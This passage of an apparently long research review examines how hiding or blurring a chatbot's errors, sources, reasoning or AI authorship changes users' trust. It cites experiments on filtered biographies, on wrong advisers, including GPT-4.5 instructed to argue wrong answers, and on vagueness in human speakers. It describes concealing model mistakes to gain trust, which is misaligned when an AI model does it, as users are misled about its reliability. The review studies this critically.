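| Confidence labels against percentages | Before the reveal | 0.13 |
| Source labels against percentages | Before the reveal | 0.16 |
| Right answers against wrong ones | Before the reveal | 0.08 |
| Right answers against wrong ones | After the reveal | 1.94 |

No indicator raised trust significantly above the plain answer, so the first two rows compare indicators with each other. The differences between indicators disappeared after the reveal, when the effect of correctness was about twelve times as large as the biggest of those differences.

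This comparison somewhat understates the relative importance of the indicators, because the researchers told participants whether the answer was right before asking them to rate the chatbot. Few users get such clear feedback. Before being told, participants were in the position of ordinary users and could hardly tell a right answer from a wrong one. Correctness barely affected their trust, and the answer's presentation mattered about as much.

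The design may also explain why source labels had so little effect. Participants saw a still image, so they could not open a source and find an error. The icons could only make the answer look better supported. Li and Aral's links were clickable and still had only a tiny effect on trust, which suggests that the appearance of a source has little influence on most people. Users may take citations for granted because they are now so common, though neither experiment tested that.

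Confidence labels could also reduce trust in a chatbot later. After the reveal, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a sign of high confidence, and by 0.41 points among those who had seen a sign of low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that a confident mistake reduces trust more because it breaks an expectation the label created.

### Hiding that AI wrote the text

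Hiding authorship is the clearest case in which concealment raises trust. In 13 experiments summarised by Akpinar and colleagues, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people and organisations lose trust when they disclose using AI, because others see their work as less legitimate. People with positive views of AI reacted less strongly.

The trust at issue here is mostly trust in the person who used AI. In another study that Akpinar and colleagues describe, labelling a text as AI-assisted didn't change trust in its quality, but it made the text's creator seem less qualified and less hard-working.

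Li and Aral's experiment included a similar comparison for search. One group saw the AI-generated answers laid out like ordinary Google results, with a statement that AI had not created them. Their trust was only 0.04 points higher on the seven-point scale, which was not significant in a permutation test (p = .27). Their willingness to share the answer with a friend was 0.14 points higher. Disclosure may matter less in search because people don't expect someone to have written the answer specially for them.

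Readers also find it hard to detect AI authorship. Akpinar and colleagues tested 69 people with machine learning expertise, who could not reliably tell which research abstracts a language model had written or edited. They still gave higher ratings to abstracts they believed a person had written, but they gave the highest ratings to abstracts that a person had written and a model had then edited.

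The experiments measured how people react to an AI label but not whether that reaction matches the error rate, so they do not settle whether the trust gained by hiding AI authorship is earned. A label does not change a text's accuracy, so readers who have checked the text have no reason to trust it less because of the label. The label can still be useful evidence for readers who have not checked, if AI-written texts of that kind contain more mistakes.

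### Hiding the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Companies often hide these steps, summarise them or replace them with a status message such as "planning". Seeing the full reasoning might make people more critical, because it gives them more to examine.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that it can have the opposite effect. Their paper, from November 2026, makes a theoretical argument and does not test what happens when a product hides the reasoning. The argument has three steps:

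1. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble human deliberation, so they encourage users to see the model as something that thinks.
2. That makes the model seem like a candidate for tasks that require judgment. It is not enough to make people defer to it, since everyone knows thinking people whose advice they would not take.
3. People defer when they also believe that the model knows more or reasons better than they do, an impression that decades of publicity about AI beating human experts have encouraged.

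The written steps may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, so a reader who finds them convincing may be trusting a false account. Lack and colleagues therefore want to discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their answers, though they accept that chain of thought can make the answers more accurate.

Kim and colleagues' results support part of this argument, since explanations made people accept more wrong answers. But those explanations justified a finished answer, whereas a model writes its reasoning steps before reaching one. The experiment also found a benefit of showing explanations, since people accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered that more than two thirds of South Americans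 live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half.

A user who could not see the explanation could not have noticed the contradiction. An explanation can help in this way even if it does not faithfully describe how the model works, as long as it contains a mistake the reader can recognise. However, most of the wrong explanations contained no contradiction, and showing those made people more likely to believe the answer.

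### What a missing source takes away

Sources make an answer look credible and help readers find errors. Removing them tends to lower trust because the answer looks less well supported, but it also tends to keep trust higher than it should be because readers can't use the sources to discover mistakes. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how many readers check sources.

Showing sources can protect users who check them and mislead those who don't, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose people accept 70% of a chatbot's wrong answers when it gives no sources. When it gives sources, people who check them accept only 35%, while those who don't check become slightly more trusting and accept 75%. If a quarter of people check, sources reduce the overall share of wrong answers accepted to 65%, so hiding them would do harm. If only 1% check, the share rises to almost 75%, so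 hiding them would help a little. The two effects cancel out when 12.5% of people check.

How often people check sources varies widely. In most groups in Do and Geyer's biography experiment, participants opened the link for more than half of the biographies, while Kim and colleagues' participants clicked in about a quarter of cases. The rate may be far lower in everyday use. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to verify it. Experiments whose participants know they will have to judge the answer may therefore overstate how well sources protect users.

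A product could try to get more users to check sources. In the 2024 hedging experiment, more people searched the internet when the AI expressed doubt in the first person. Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* reports a pilot with just six people in which "I'm not sure" raised source checking from 30% to 70%. But checking only helps if the source is good enough to expose the error. A random citation gives an answer most of the appearance of support that a relevant one would, and a careful reader who checks it can learn only that it doesn't support the answer.

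These experiments mostly measured first impressions, so they may have missed the main way that leaving out sources could raise trust. Someone who spends months using a chatbot that gives no sources may rarely learn that an answer was wrong, and so may keep trusting the chatbot long after a user with good sources would have grown more careful.

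## Experiments on vague and evasive human speakers

Researchers studied vague speakers for decades before chatbots existed, and people now use that work to explain why hiding doubt might make an AI seem trustworthy. In some experiments people readily accepted general or evasive statements, but in others they preferred a precise claim to a vague one even when the precise claim was wrong. Much of this research was about opinions, personalities or debates, so it may not apply to a chatbot that gets a date wrong.

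### Equivocation and strategic ambiguity

Do and Geyer cite two older works in support of blurring. One reports an experiment and the other makes an argument.

M. Lee Williams and Blaine Goss published the experiment, *Equivocation: Character Insurance*, in 1975. Do and Geyer cite it for the finding that deliberate vagueness helps speakers keep their credibility. The research concerned speakers whose listeners disagree with them. In a 1974 doctoral dissertation, *The effects of deliberate vagueness*, Williams had already studied vagueness alongside the order in which a speaker raises points that listeners agree with and points they disagree with.

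The 1975 experiment is only weak evidence about the effects of blurring factual errors. A politician who is vague about an unpopular tax plan is hiding an opinion, which voters may dislike but can't look up and find to be false. When a chatbot blurs a wrong date, it hides a factual mistake that would help users judge how far to trust its other dates.

In a 1984 article on strategic ambiguity in organisations, Eisenberg argues against treating clarity as the standard for good communication, because people at work have several goals that often conflict. Departments with different aims can all support a broadly worded mission statement, for example, and the wording leaves room to change course later. Eisenberg also argues that ambiguity amplifies what people already think of the speaker. If so, vagueness should help a trusted source and hurt a distrusted one, so a fair test on AI answers would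 have to measure participants' trust before they read the answers.

The mission statement works because each reader can give it a different meaning. "Another country in the 1950s" means much the same to everyone but contains less information. Do and Geyer allowed their language model either kind of vagueness, asking for wording that was open to "various interpretations" or that obscured details. Eisenberg's argument is mainly about the first kind, and the architect example illustrates the second.

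Vagueness can also damage a speaker's reputation. In a study of 463 people, Edwards and Bello (*Interpretations of messages*, 2001) found that equivocation seemed more polite than blunt criticism but less honest and less competent. A second study, of 496 people, confirmed the results for politeness and honesty. In a 2005 paper with the same main title, 354 people read about a classmate commenting on a bad speech, and they also judged blunt criticism more honest and more competent than equivocation.

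Those readers knew that the speech was bad, so they could see what the classmate was avoiding. Someone reading about an obscure architect lacks such knowledge and may not realise that "another country" replaced a wrong answer. Users probably penalise AI answers for equivocation mainly when they already know roughly what the answer should be.

### One personality sketch for 39 students

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) is the classic demonstration that general statements can pass for specific ones. Bertram Forer, a psychologist, gave 39 students in an introductory class a personality test he had devised. A week later he handed each of them a typed sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book, such as "Security is one of your major goals in life."

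The students rated the sketch about 4.3 out of 5 on average for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. They also marked each of the 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 of them on average.

Many of those statements were probably true of the students. For example, 38 of the 39 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, which is true of most people. In a review of the research that followed, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly (1985) object to calling such people gullible. They point out that people accept many of these statements because the statements fit and because they have nothing to compare them with.

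The students were wrong to trust the test. All but one rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for revealing personality, although their answers had not affected the sketch they received. One student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the test 4. Students who accepted more statements rated the sketch higher, but the number they accepted was not significantly related to their ratings of the test.

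A reader who credits the model for an accurate filtered biography may be making the same mistake. Forer warned against trusting an instrument just because its prediction was confirmed, and his experiment shows that people can do this even when the instrument contributed nothing.

Because every student received the same sketch, the experiment does not show that general wording raised the ratings. A 1984 study by Harris and Greene, which Dickson and Kelly describe, compared a general profile with students' genuine results from an established personality test. Students rated the general profile as more accurate but less individual. They could apparently tell that a description was true of them but not specific to them, at least when asked about both. Most trust questionnaires include no equivalent pair of questions about AI answers.

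### Flattery, status and computers

Later studies found that people usually rated these profiles higher when they were described as written "for you", and that favourable profiles were rated higher than unfavourable ones. Both findings are relevant to a chatbot that assesses a user's personality or career prospects, but they have little to do with a biography of a stranger.

The status of the person delivering the profile mattered less than one might expect. In one comparison, profiles from a psychologist averaged 4.38 out of 5 and those from admittedly inexperienced students averaged 4.05, which the researchers treated as equally acceptable. Dickson and Kelly conclude that status matters mainly when the feedback is unfavourable. They also found no significant difference between computer-scored and human-scored profiles. This suggests the effect does not need a human author, but the studies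 date from the 1970s and 1980s, when people viewed computer printouts differently from how they view chatbots now.

In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people fill in astrology and personality questionnaires and play a simulated investment game. Participants then read predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology and personality psychology. The researchers had made up all the predictions, and gave half of the participants favourable ones and the other half unfavourable ones.

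Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the AI's predictions convincing, but their estimates support this only for favourable predictions. In their statistical model, the reference group, which received favourable predictions, gave them an estimated perceived validity of 5.10 out of 7. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower, at about 3.9, which is just below the midpoint of the scale and suggests that people were roughly neutral about them.

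Astrology scored 0.66 points below AI, while personality psychology scored about the same as AI. People who believed more in the paranormal also found the AI's predictions more valid. A more analytical thinking style made no significant difference.

Any trust in these predictions was unwarranted, because no AI had analysed anyone's behaviour. But Lee and colleagues varied the supposed source and the favourability of the predictions, not how vague they were, so the experiment does not show that vague wording made the AI convincing. In a master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) also reports that people found favourable predictions more personalised, reliable and useful. The thesis also had 238 participants, apparently the same people, so it should not count as a replication.

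### Speakers who answer a different question

A speaker can also hide a gap by answering a different question from the one asked. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, tested this with a mock political debate. The second speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care. The researchers changed only the question he was asked, which was about health care, illegal drugs or, in one study, the War on Terror. Listeners then tried to identify that question from four options.

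In the first study, with 333 people, 85% correctly picked the question the moderator had asked when it was about health care, but only 45% did when it was about drugs. Guessing would have given 25%. Most of those who picked wrongly after the drugs question thought the moderator had asked about health care.

Two further studies, of 243 and 275 people, also measured what listeners thought of the speaker. Each rating below is the average of answers to four questions about how trustworthy, likeable, honest and capable he seemed.

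| Study | What the speaker did | Remembered the question | Rating of speaker (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Answered the question | 82% | 3.46 |
| Second | Answered a similar question | 54% | 3.28 |
| Second | Answered a very different question | 70% | 2.75 |
| Third | Answered the question fluently | 84% | 3.31 |
| Third | Answered the question with pauses and "um"s | 84% | 2.78 |
| Third | Answered a similar question fluently | 67% | 3.24 |

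Listeners trusted a speaker who dodged the question more than one who fumbled the answer, but no more than one who answered directly and fluently. This suggests that they cared more about delivery than about relevance.

Rogers and Norton say listeners didn't penalize the similar answer because they were busy forming an impression of the speaker and missed the dodge. That can only be part of the explanation, because in the second study, listeners who remembered the drugs question rated the speaker about as highly as those who did not (the correlation was .08). Some people may notice that an answer is slightly off the point and not mind. When he dodged the War on Terror question, by contrast, people who remembered it rated him much lower.

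The fourth study gives a reason to doubt that this kind of dodge works as well in a chat window. Among people who watched the speaker dodge the drugs question, 39% remembered the question when its text wasn't shown, compared with 88% when the text stayed on the screen during his answer. A typed question usually stays visible above a chatbot's answer, and the user who wrote it presumably wants it answered. Voice assistants provide no such reminder, and the text might not help much when the question itself is vague. Rogers and Norton suspect that broad captions such as "the economy" could make dodging easier.

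### Profound nonsense and decorative mathematics

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, studied sentences with no intended meaning, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena." The sentences came from websites that randomly arrange buzzwords in a grammatical order. In the first of four studies, 280 university students rated ten of these sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. More reflective thinkers tended to give lower ratings.

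People can find a statement profound without trusting its source on factual matters. A reader can check whether an architect emigrated in the 1950s, but not whether wholeness quiets infinite phenomena. The result may apply to a chatbot giving spiritual or motivational advice, but it is weak evidence about vague factual claims.

Eriksson (2012), in *The Nonsense Math Effect*, found that irrelevant technical material can also impress people. In the experiment, 200 people with postgraduate degrees judged the quality of two research abstracts. One abstract, chosen at random, included an extra sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper. Among people trained in the humanities or social sciences, 62% rated the abstract with the equation higher. Among those trained in mathematics, science or technology, 46% did, so they showed no preference for it.

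An equation looks exact, so this experiment is not good evidence that vagueness impresses readers, although people sometimes cite it that way. The equation was probably persuasive because mathematics has prestige among people who could not tell that it was irrelevant. It is more like the random citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, which also looked like support but provided none. This result should carry over to AI answers fairly well, since a chatbot can easily add equations, statistics or references that its user cannot assess.

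### Preferring a precise error to a vague truth

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, found that people often prefer a narrow estimate that is wrong to a broad one that is right. This suggests that vagueness doesn't generally make speakers more credible. One question asked how much the US government had spent on education in a particular year. One estimate was $18 to $20 billion and the other was $20 to $40 billion. Most people preferred the first, even though they knew the true figure was $22.5 billion, which only the second included.

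Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In their model, people prefer the estimate with the lower value of

$$L = \frac{|t-m|}{g} + \alpha \ln g$$

Here *t* is the true value, *m* is the midpoint of the estimate and *g* is its width. The first term measures the error relative to the width, and the second penalizes vagueness. α indicates how much the reader cares about precision.

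The narrow education estimate has a midpoint of 19 and a width of 2, so *L* is 1.75 + 0.69α. The broad one has a midpoint of 30 and a width of 20, so *L* is about 0.38 + 3.00α. The narrow estimate has the lower score whenever α is above roughly 0.6. People who prefer the narrow estimate are not necessarily confused, because the broad one, "$20 to $40 billion", is true but not very useful.

The same formula can suggest when a vaguer date would be better. Suppose α is 1, and treat "1950" as one year wide and "the 1950s" as ten years wide with a midpoint of 1955. If the architect moved in 1953, "1950" scores 3.0 and "the 1950s" scores 2.5, so a reader who knows the truth should prefer "the 1950s", which has the lower score. If he moved in 1951, the scores are 1.0 and 2.7, and the reader should prefer "1950" even though it is wrong. Readers should therefore like blurring least when the model's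 original date was nearly right, which is also when blurring is easiest.

These preferences depend on the reader knowing the right answer. A reader who doesn't know it can see how precise a claim is but not how far off, so the exact year may look better however wrong it is. This fits the results of Wu and colleagues, whose participants found detailed AI responses more persuasive.

Do and Geyer's participants trusted the system more when it was vague, which looks like the opposite result. But they had a reference page and were judging whether statements were true or false, so a near miss counted as an error and being informative earned little credit. They also never saw the exact and vague versions side by side, as Yaniv and Foster's participants did. Someone choosing between two chatbots might well prefer the one that gives dates, even if some are slightly wrong.

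### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Vague advice often comes from someone who sounds unsure, so it is easy to confuse a dislike of vagueness with a dislike of low confidence. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, studied confidence by showing people forecasts from two invented financial advisers about whether various stocks would rise. One gave moderate probabilities, and the other gave extreme ones and was overconfident. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, meaning that people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge.

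Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the adviser's manner from the content of the advice. Across 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports match, then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes, stated a probability or said that one result was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice acknowledged uncertainty.

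This distinction helps to explain the AI results. A blurred biography that says "in the 1950s" gives a range without any sign of doubt, while "I'm not sure, but he moved in 1950" gives an exact date in an unsure voice. On Gaertig and Simmons's account, the range should do little harm to the AI's reputation and the unsure answer should do more. Kim and colleagues' hedging experiment partly fits this account. First-person hedges made people less keen to use the system but left their trust in it almost unchanged.

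Nobody can know the result of tomorrow's match yet, so a forecaster who gives a range is being honest. The architect's date, however, is already fixed and anyone can look it up, so a reader might reasonably expect a good source to know it. *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research suggesting that such expectations matter. In that research, hedges usually made arguments seem less sound and their authors less credible, but they made descriptions of medical research seem more trustworthy.

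### From human speakers to chatbots

Gaertig and Simmons's distinction seems the most likely of these findings to apply to written AI answers, because it depends on wording, and a chatbot, like a person, can state a range confidently or an exact figure hesitantly. The preference for precision should also carry over, particularly among users who want to act on an answer. For example, someone booking a train needs a more exact departure time than "in the afternoon".

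Part of Forer's result also does not depend on flattery. People can judge a text correctly and still give too much credit to whatever produced it, whether the text is about themselves or an architect. The high acceptance rate is less likely to carry over to blurred biographies, because the students were comparing general statements with their own lives, where they could nearly always find something that fitted. A reader who compares a blurred biography with a reference page has much less freedom to make it fit.

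Findings that depend on a speaker's voice and manner are harder to apply to text. Stokes and colleagues compared speech, text and charts for communicating an uncertain overnight temperature. People trusted speech most, even though it sometimes led them to make risky decisions. With text, they made more rational decisions but felt less confident in them. People may therefore give a spoken AI answer some of the trust they give a fluent debater, while the same words on a screen leave them more doubtful and give them time to reread the question.

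## Why readers may not discount what is withheld

The filtered biographies each replaced about 15 false claims with bracketed dots or vague phrases. People who read these versions trusted the system more than people who saw the false claims, even though they could have taken the dots and vague phrases as signs that the model was often wrong. Five mechanisms could explain this, and several may affect the same reader at once.

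| Mechanism | What the reader does | Evidence from AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors to find | Checks some claims, finds no mistakes and thinks better of the system | Good, though no experiment isolates it |
| Silence is not a warning | Notices a gap but does not count it against the system | One indirect comparison; the main evidence is a game between people |
| Unmarked claims seem checked | Sees warnings on some claims and assumes the rest passed a check | Conflicting hints; the clear evidence is about news headlines |
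| Readers fill in the detail | Takes a vague phrase to mean the right precise thing | Inferred from the puzzle study |
| Doubt seems candid | Takes an admission of doubt as a sign of honesty | Several tests, mostly negative |

### A reader who checks four claims

A simple model illustrates how much the lack of visible errors alone could affect a reader's trust, though it isn't meant to describe how people actually think. Suppose a system gets 57% of its claims right, like the one in the biography experiment. A reader doesn't know how accurate it is, so she treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. She then checks four claims against a reference page and revises her estimate.

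The standard method for this revision is the Beta-binomial update. It represents her belief about the system's accuracy, θ, as a Beta distribution with two parameters, which work like running counts of true and false claims. Both start at 1, which represents complete ignorance. Each true claim adds 1 to the first count, and each false claim adds 1 to the second. Her estimate is the first count divided by the total. If *k* of the *n* claims she checks are true, then

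$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k), \qquad \text{estimate} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

With the original text, the chance that all four claims are true is 0.57⁴, or about 0.11. The other outcomes are more likely to reveal a problem:

| True claims out of four | Chance with the original text | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 11% | 0.83 |

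Her estimate averages 0.55, close to the truth. If a filter has removed or blurred every false claim, all four checks succeed and her estimate is always 5/6, or about 0.83.

More checking makes the problem worse. If 19 true claims pass the filter and a reader checks them all, her estimate of accuracy rises to 20/21, or about 0.95. That is close to the text's actual accuracy of 100%, but much higher than the model's.

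She could correct the mistake by counting every deleted claim as a miss. With 19 true claims and 15 deleted ones, her estimate would be 20/36, or about 0.56. But one pair of dots can hide several claims, as in the sentence about the architect, which loses both the move to Paris and its date. If the 15 deletions left only eight visible gaps, she would count eight misses and estimate 20/29, or about 0.69. Blurring makes counting even harder, because she would have to recognise "in the 1950s" as a failed claim rather than ordinary biographical wording.

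Do and Geyer think participants noticed the improvement in the text. Ratings of its correctness rose by about 0.62 points, almost as much as trust in the system, as one would expect if people judged the system by its text. But the two ratings came from different questions, so their similar increases are only weak evidence for this explanation. Researchers could test it by varying how many errors remain in the text while keeping the number of gaps the same.

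### How well people estimate an adviser's error rate

The model assumes that people who find mistakes think less of the system and rely on it less. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that this often doesn't happen. In their first two experiments, 251 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

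On the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question the student had been unsure about, and the adviser always disagreed with the student. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. At the end, the students rated from 1 to 7 how often the adviser had said incorrect things.

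| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Followed on the fifth, with feedback | Rated error frequency, with feedback | Followed on the fifth, no feedback | Rated error frequency, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 3.0 | 90% | 3.0 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 4.6 | 88% | 4.0 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 5.6 | 89% | 4.0 |

Without feedback, students could tell that the always-right adviser made fewer mistakes, but they rated the other two the same. About 90% followed the adviser whatever its record, so they did not act on even the difference they had noticed.

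During the first four conversations, when the students had strong opinions of their own, they gave in to the always-wrong adviser in only 53% of disagreements, compared with 83% for the always-right one. So they rejected nearly half of the false claims they disagreed with, but still followed the same adviser on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

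A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It ended with a question that each student had already answered correctly and confidently. An always-wrong adviser talked 21% of the students who had received feedback out of the right answer, compared with 48% of those who had not. Without feedback, an always-right adviser persuaded 38%, not significantly different from the 48%. This time, students' ratings of how often the adviser erred matched its record only if they had received feedback, so the limited awareness found in the second experiment may not be reliable.

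These advisers gave complete answers and argued for them fluently, and the students had five short conversations and no reward for accuracy. The experiments therefore show how poorly people estimate error rates, but they don't test how people react to withheld information. They do suggest that a system that hides its errors would gain trust mostly from people who check its claims. Do and Geyer's participants had a reference page that the researchers told them to treat as accurate, so anyone who looked up a false claim got authoritative feedback. People without such feedback may barely lower their trust when they see an error, and hiding the error would then gain the system little.

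The results also suggest that the reader in the model starts out too sceptical. In a fourth experiment, people who disagreed with an adviser on their first question gave way to GPT-5 83% of the time and to a human adviser 50% of the time. If the reader instead starts with counts of 8 true and 2 false claims, the initial estimate is 0.80. Four true claims raise it only to 0.86, while two true and two false claims lower it to 0.71. In this version of the model, a filter mostly preserves the trust that people already have.

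### When silence should count as bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that hiding bad information should not work at all. The argument is now known as unravelling. Suppose five companies each sell a chatbot, and the chatbots get 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of their claims right. Each company can publish its figure or withhold it, but it can't lie.

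If all five companies keep quiet, buyers assume each is average, at 70%, so the best company gains by publishing. The average for the other four is then 65%, so the company at 80% publishes too. That lowers the average to 60%, so the company at 70% publishes, and then the company at 60%. Only the worst company has nothing to gain, and buyers can infer from its silence exactly how bad it is. A reader who applied this reasoning to the biographies would assume that every gap hid something the model could not support.

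The argument holds only if the sender has the information and the receiver knows this. Publishing must also be cheap, and false reports must be impossible or easy to expose. Finally, receivers must think through what a sender's silence implies, and senders must do the same when they predict how receivers will react.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the prediction in a simple game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted with or without it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Both their actions and their stated beliefs showed this.

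The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. A company that has tested its product on users could likewise decide what to leave out based on how it expects them to react. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence."

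Withheld information is harder to discount in an AI answer than in a disclosure game. A biography may lack a date because the date failed a check, because nobody knows it or because it did not seem worth including. People also find it hard to tell why a system is unreliable. In the first of the adviser experiments, students who had received feedback knew that the always-wrong adviser was unreliable, but they rated honest error and deliberate instruction as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7).

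The biography experiment indirectly tests this for AI answers. Readers who took gaps as warnings should have trusted the version with visible dots less than the blurred one. Trust was equally high for both, but with about 30 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.3 points. The dots may therefore have lowered trust slightly, but probably by less than hiding the errors raised it.

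People sometimes treat an omission as a warning. In the 2025 experiment on sources by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, some participants overruled the AI when it gave none. They knew it could give sources because they had seen it do so for other questions. The economists' argument should work best in this situation. If a product always leaves out its sources, users have no sourced answers to compare with the unsourced ones.

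### What a warning implies about everything else

Marking some claims as doubtful may make the unmarked ones look safer. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They also showed that this inference can be reasonable. If fact-checkers tag some false headlines, an untagged headline is either unchecked or has passed a check, and the second possibility should make it a little more believable.

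A simplified version of their model assumes that fact-checkers never make mistakes. Let *p* be the share of all claims that are true and *c* the chance that a false claim gets a tag. The share of untagged claims that are true is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-c)}$$

If a system is right 57% of the time and a filter tags half of its errors, 73% of the untagged claims are true. Readers should trust the untagged claims more, but they can't tell which 27% are false.

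In the first study, 5,271 Americans judged the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the 12 false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers." On a scale from 0 to 1, participants who saw no labels rated false headlines 0.220 on average. Those who saw labels rated labelled false headlines 0.187 and unlabelled false ones 0.229. The increase for unlabelled headlines is tiny, about a third as large as the effect of the label. But 21.5% of the participants who were asked what a missing label meant said that someone had checked and verified the headline.

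The effect was larger in the second study, where a red "FALSE" stamp covered 12 of the 16 false headlines. The 1,568 participants, all of whom sometimes shared political content online, said whether they would share each headline.

| Headlines | No stamps used | "FALSE" stamps used |
|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

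Participants had reason to favour the unstamped headlines, since 16 of those 20 were true. The stamps also reduced average willingness to share the 16 false headlines, stamped and unstamped together, from about 30% to 21%. If the stamps had covered fewer than about a third of the false headlines, and their effects on stamped and unstamped headlines had stayed the same size, average willingness to share false headlines would have risen. In practice, the boost to unstamped headlines should shrink if people know that checks are rare.

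The evidence on AI answers is mixed. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, one group saw hedges triggered by the model's own uncertainty. When a wrong move had no hedge, this group rated it as more likely to be right than the group that never saw hedges did (67.3 against 61.1 out of 100), even though they thought those messages sounded less confident. The researchers did not test that difference for significance. In the 2024 hedging experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, by contrast, people who saw first-person hedges on some answers also accepted fewer of the wrong answers that had none.

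The difference may come from what people believed about the checks. Pennycook and colleagues told participants in the second study that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Readers who see "I'm not sure" learn that the AI has doubts, but not that anyone has checked its other answers. A notice such as "we removed claims we could not verify" would be more like the stamps and might make people too confident in any false claims that remain.

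Pennycook and colleagues also found a remedy. When they stamped 12 of the 16 true headlines "TRUE" as well, it was clear that the unstamped headlines hadn't been checked, and people were slightly less willing to share them than when no headlines had stamps.

Labelling true claims may not work as well in an AI answer. Biography readers who saw the true claims in blue trusted the system hardly more than readers of the plain text. They also rated their experience of working with the AI significantly lower than the removal group did (3.13 against 3.82 out of 5). Do and Geyer suggest that emphasizing the true parts so heavily may have looked manipulative or raised expectations too high. But everything unmarked in that version was false, so it did not test separating checked claims from unchecked ones.

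### Readers who supply the missing detail

A vague phrase can seem right because the reader fills in the missing detail. In the puzzle, a person who wants the clockwise pink spiral and reads "I placed the pink spiral" will probably picture the clockwise one. Poelitz and colleagues cite research by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan on how people establish that they understand each other. To save effort, speakers often start with a rough description and add detail only if the listener seems confused. Between people, repeating a phrase can therefore be a sensible way to show understanding.

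When an AI restates its instructions by simply copying the wording, the restatement is poor evidence that it understood them. The restatement is also least informative when mistakes are most likely, because vague instructions lead to both vaguer restatements and more errors. In one study, the models' error rate rose from 0% to 77% as instructions went from over-specified to vague.

The puzzle results fit this explanation, because precise descriptions helped people reject wrong moves without making the AI sound less confident. But participants may instead have accepted vague messages because they had no reason to object, without imagining any particular piece. Asking participants to pick out the piece they thought the AI had placed could have distinguished these explanations.

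Nobody has tested the idea on blurred text. A reader who sees "another country in the 1950s," opens the reference page and finds "Brussels, 1953" may conclude that the AI was right. That would count as a success in the model of the reader who checks four claims, although the reader supplied the city and the year. Forer's students did something similar when they matched general statements to their own lives. Under Grice's cooperative principle, readers would also tend to do this, because people who assume a speaker is being helpful look for a reading that makes the statement true.

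The blurring group could have scored high on the test statements even if this is true, because anyone who took the missing details from the reference page would have taken the right ones. A better test would be to ask readers of blurred biographies how many exact dates they expect the AI to get right. If they give a higher number than readers of the original text, they are crediting the AI with details it did not have.

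### Doubt as a sign of candour

Most tests on AI answers have not found that admitting doubt makes an AI seem honest and leads people to trust the rest of what it says. First-person hedges left trust almost unchanged in the 2024 hedging experiment. The best evidence for such an effect is the word game in which people trusted moderately hedged advice most, but that advice also helped them play better.

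Two earlier studies that Do and Geyer cite also suggest that showing uncertainty lowers trust. Vössing and colleagues (2022) found that people trusted an AI system more when it explained its reasoning and less when it gave information about its uncertainty. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) studied explanations that show how much each input influenced a model's prediction. They found that suppressing influences with uncertain estimates increased people's trust in the model.

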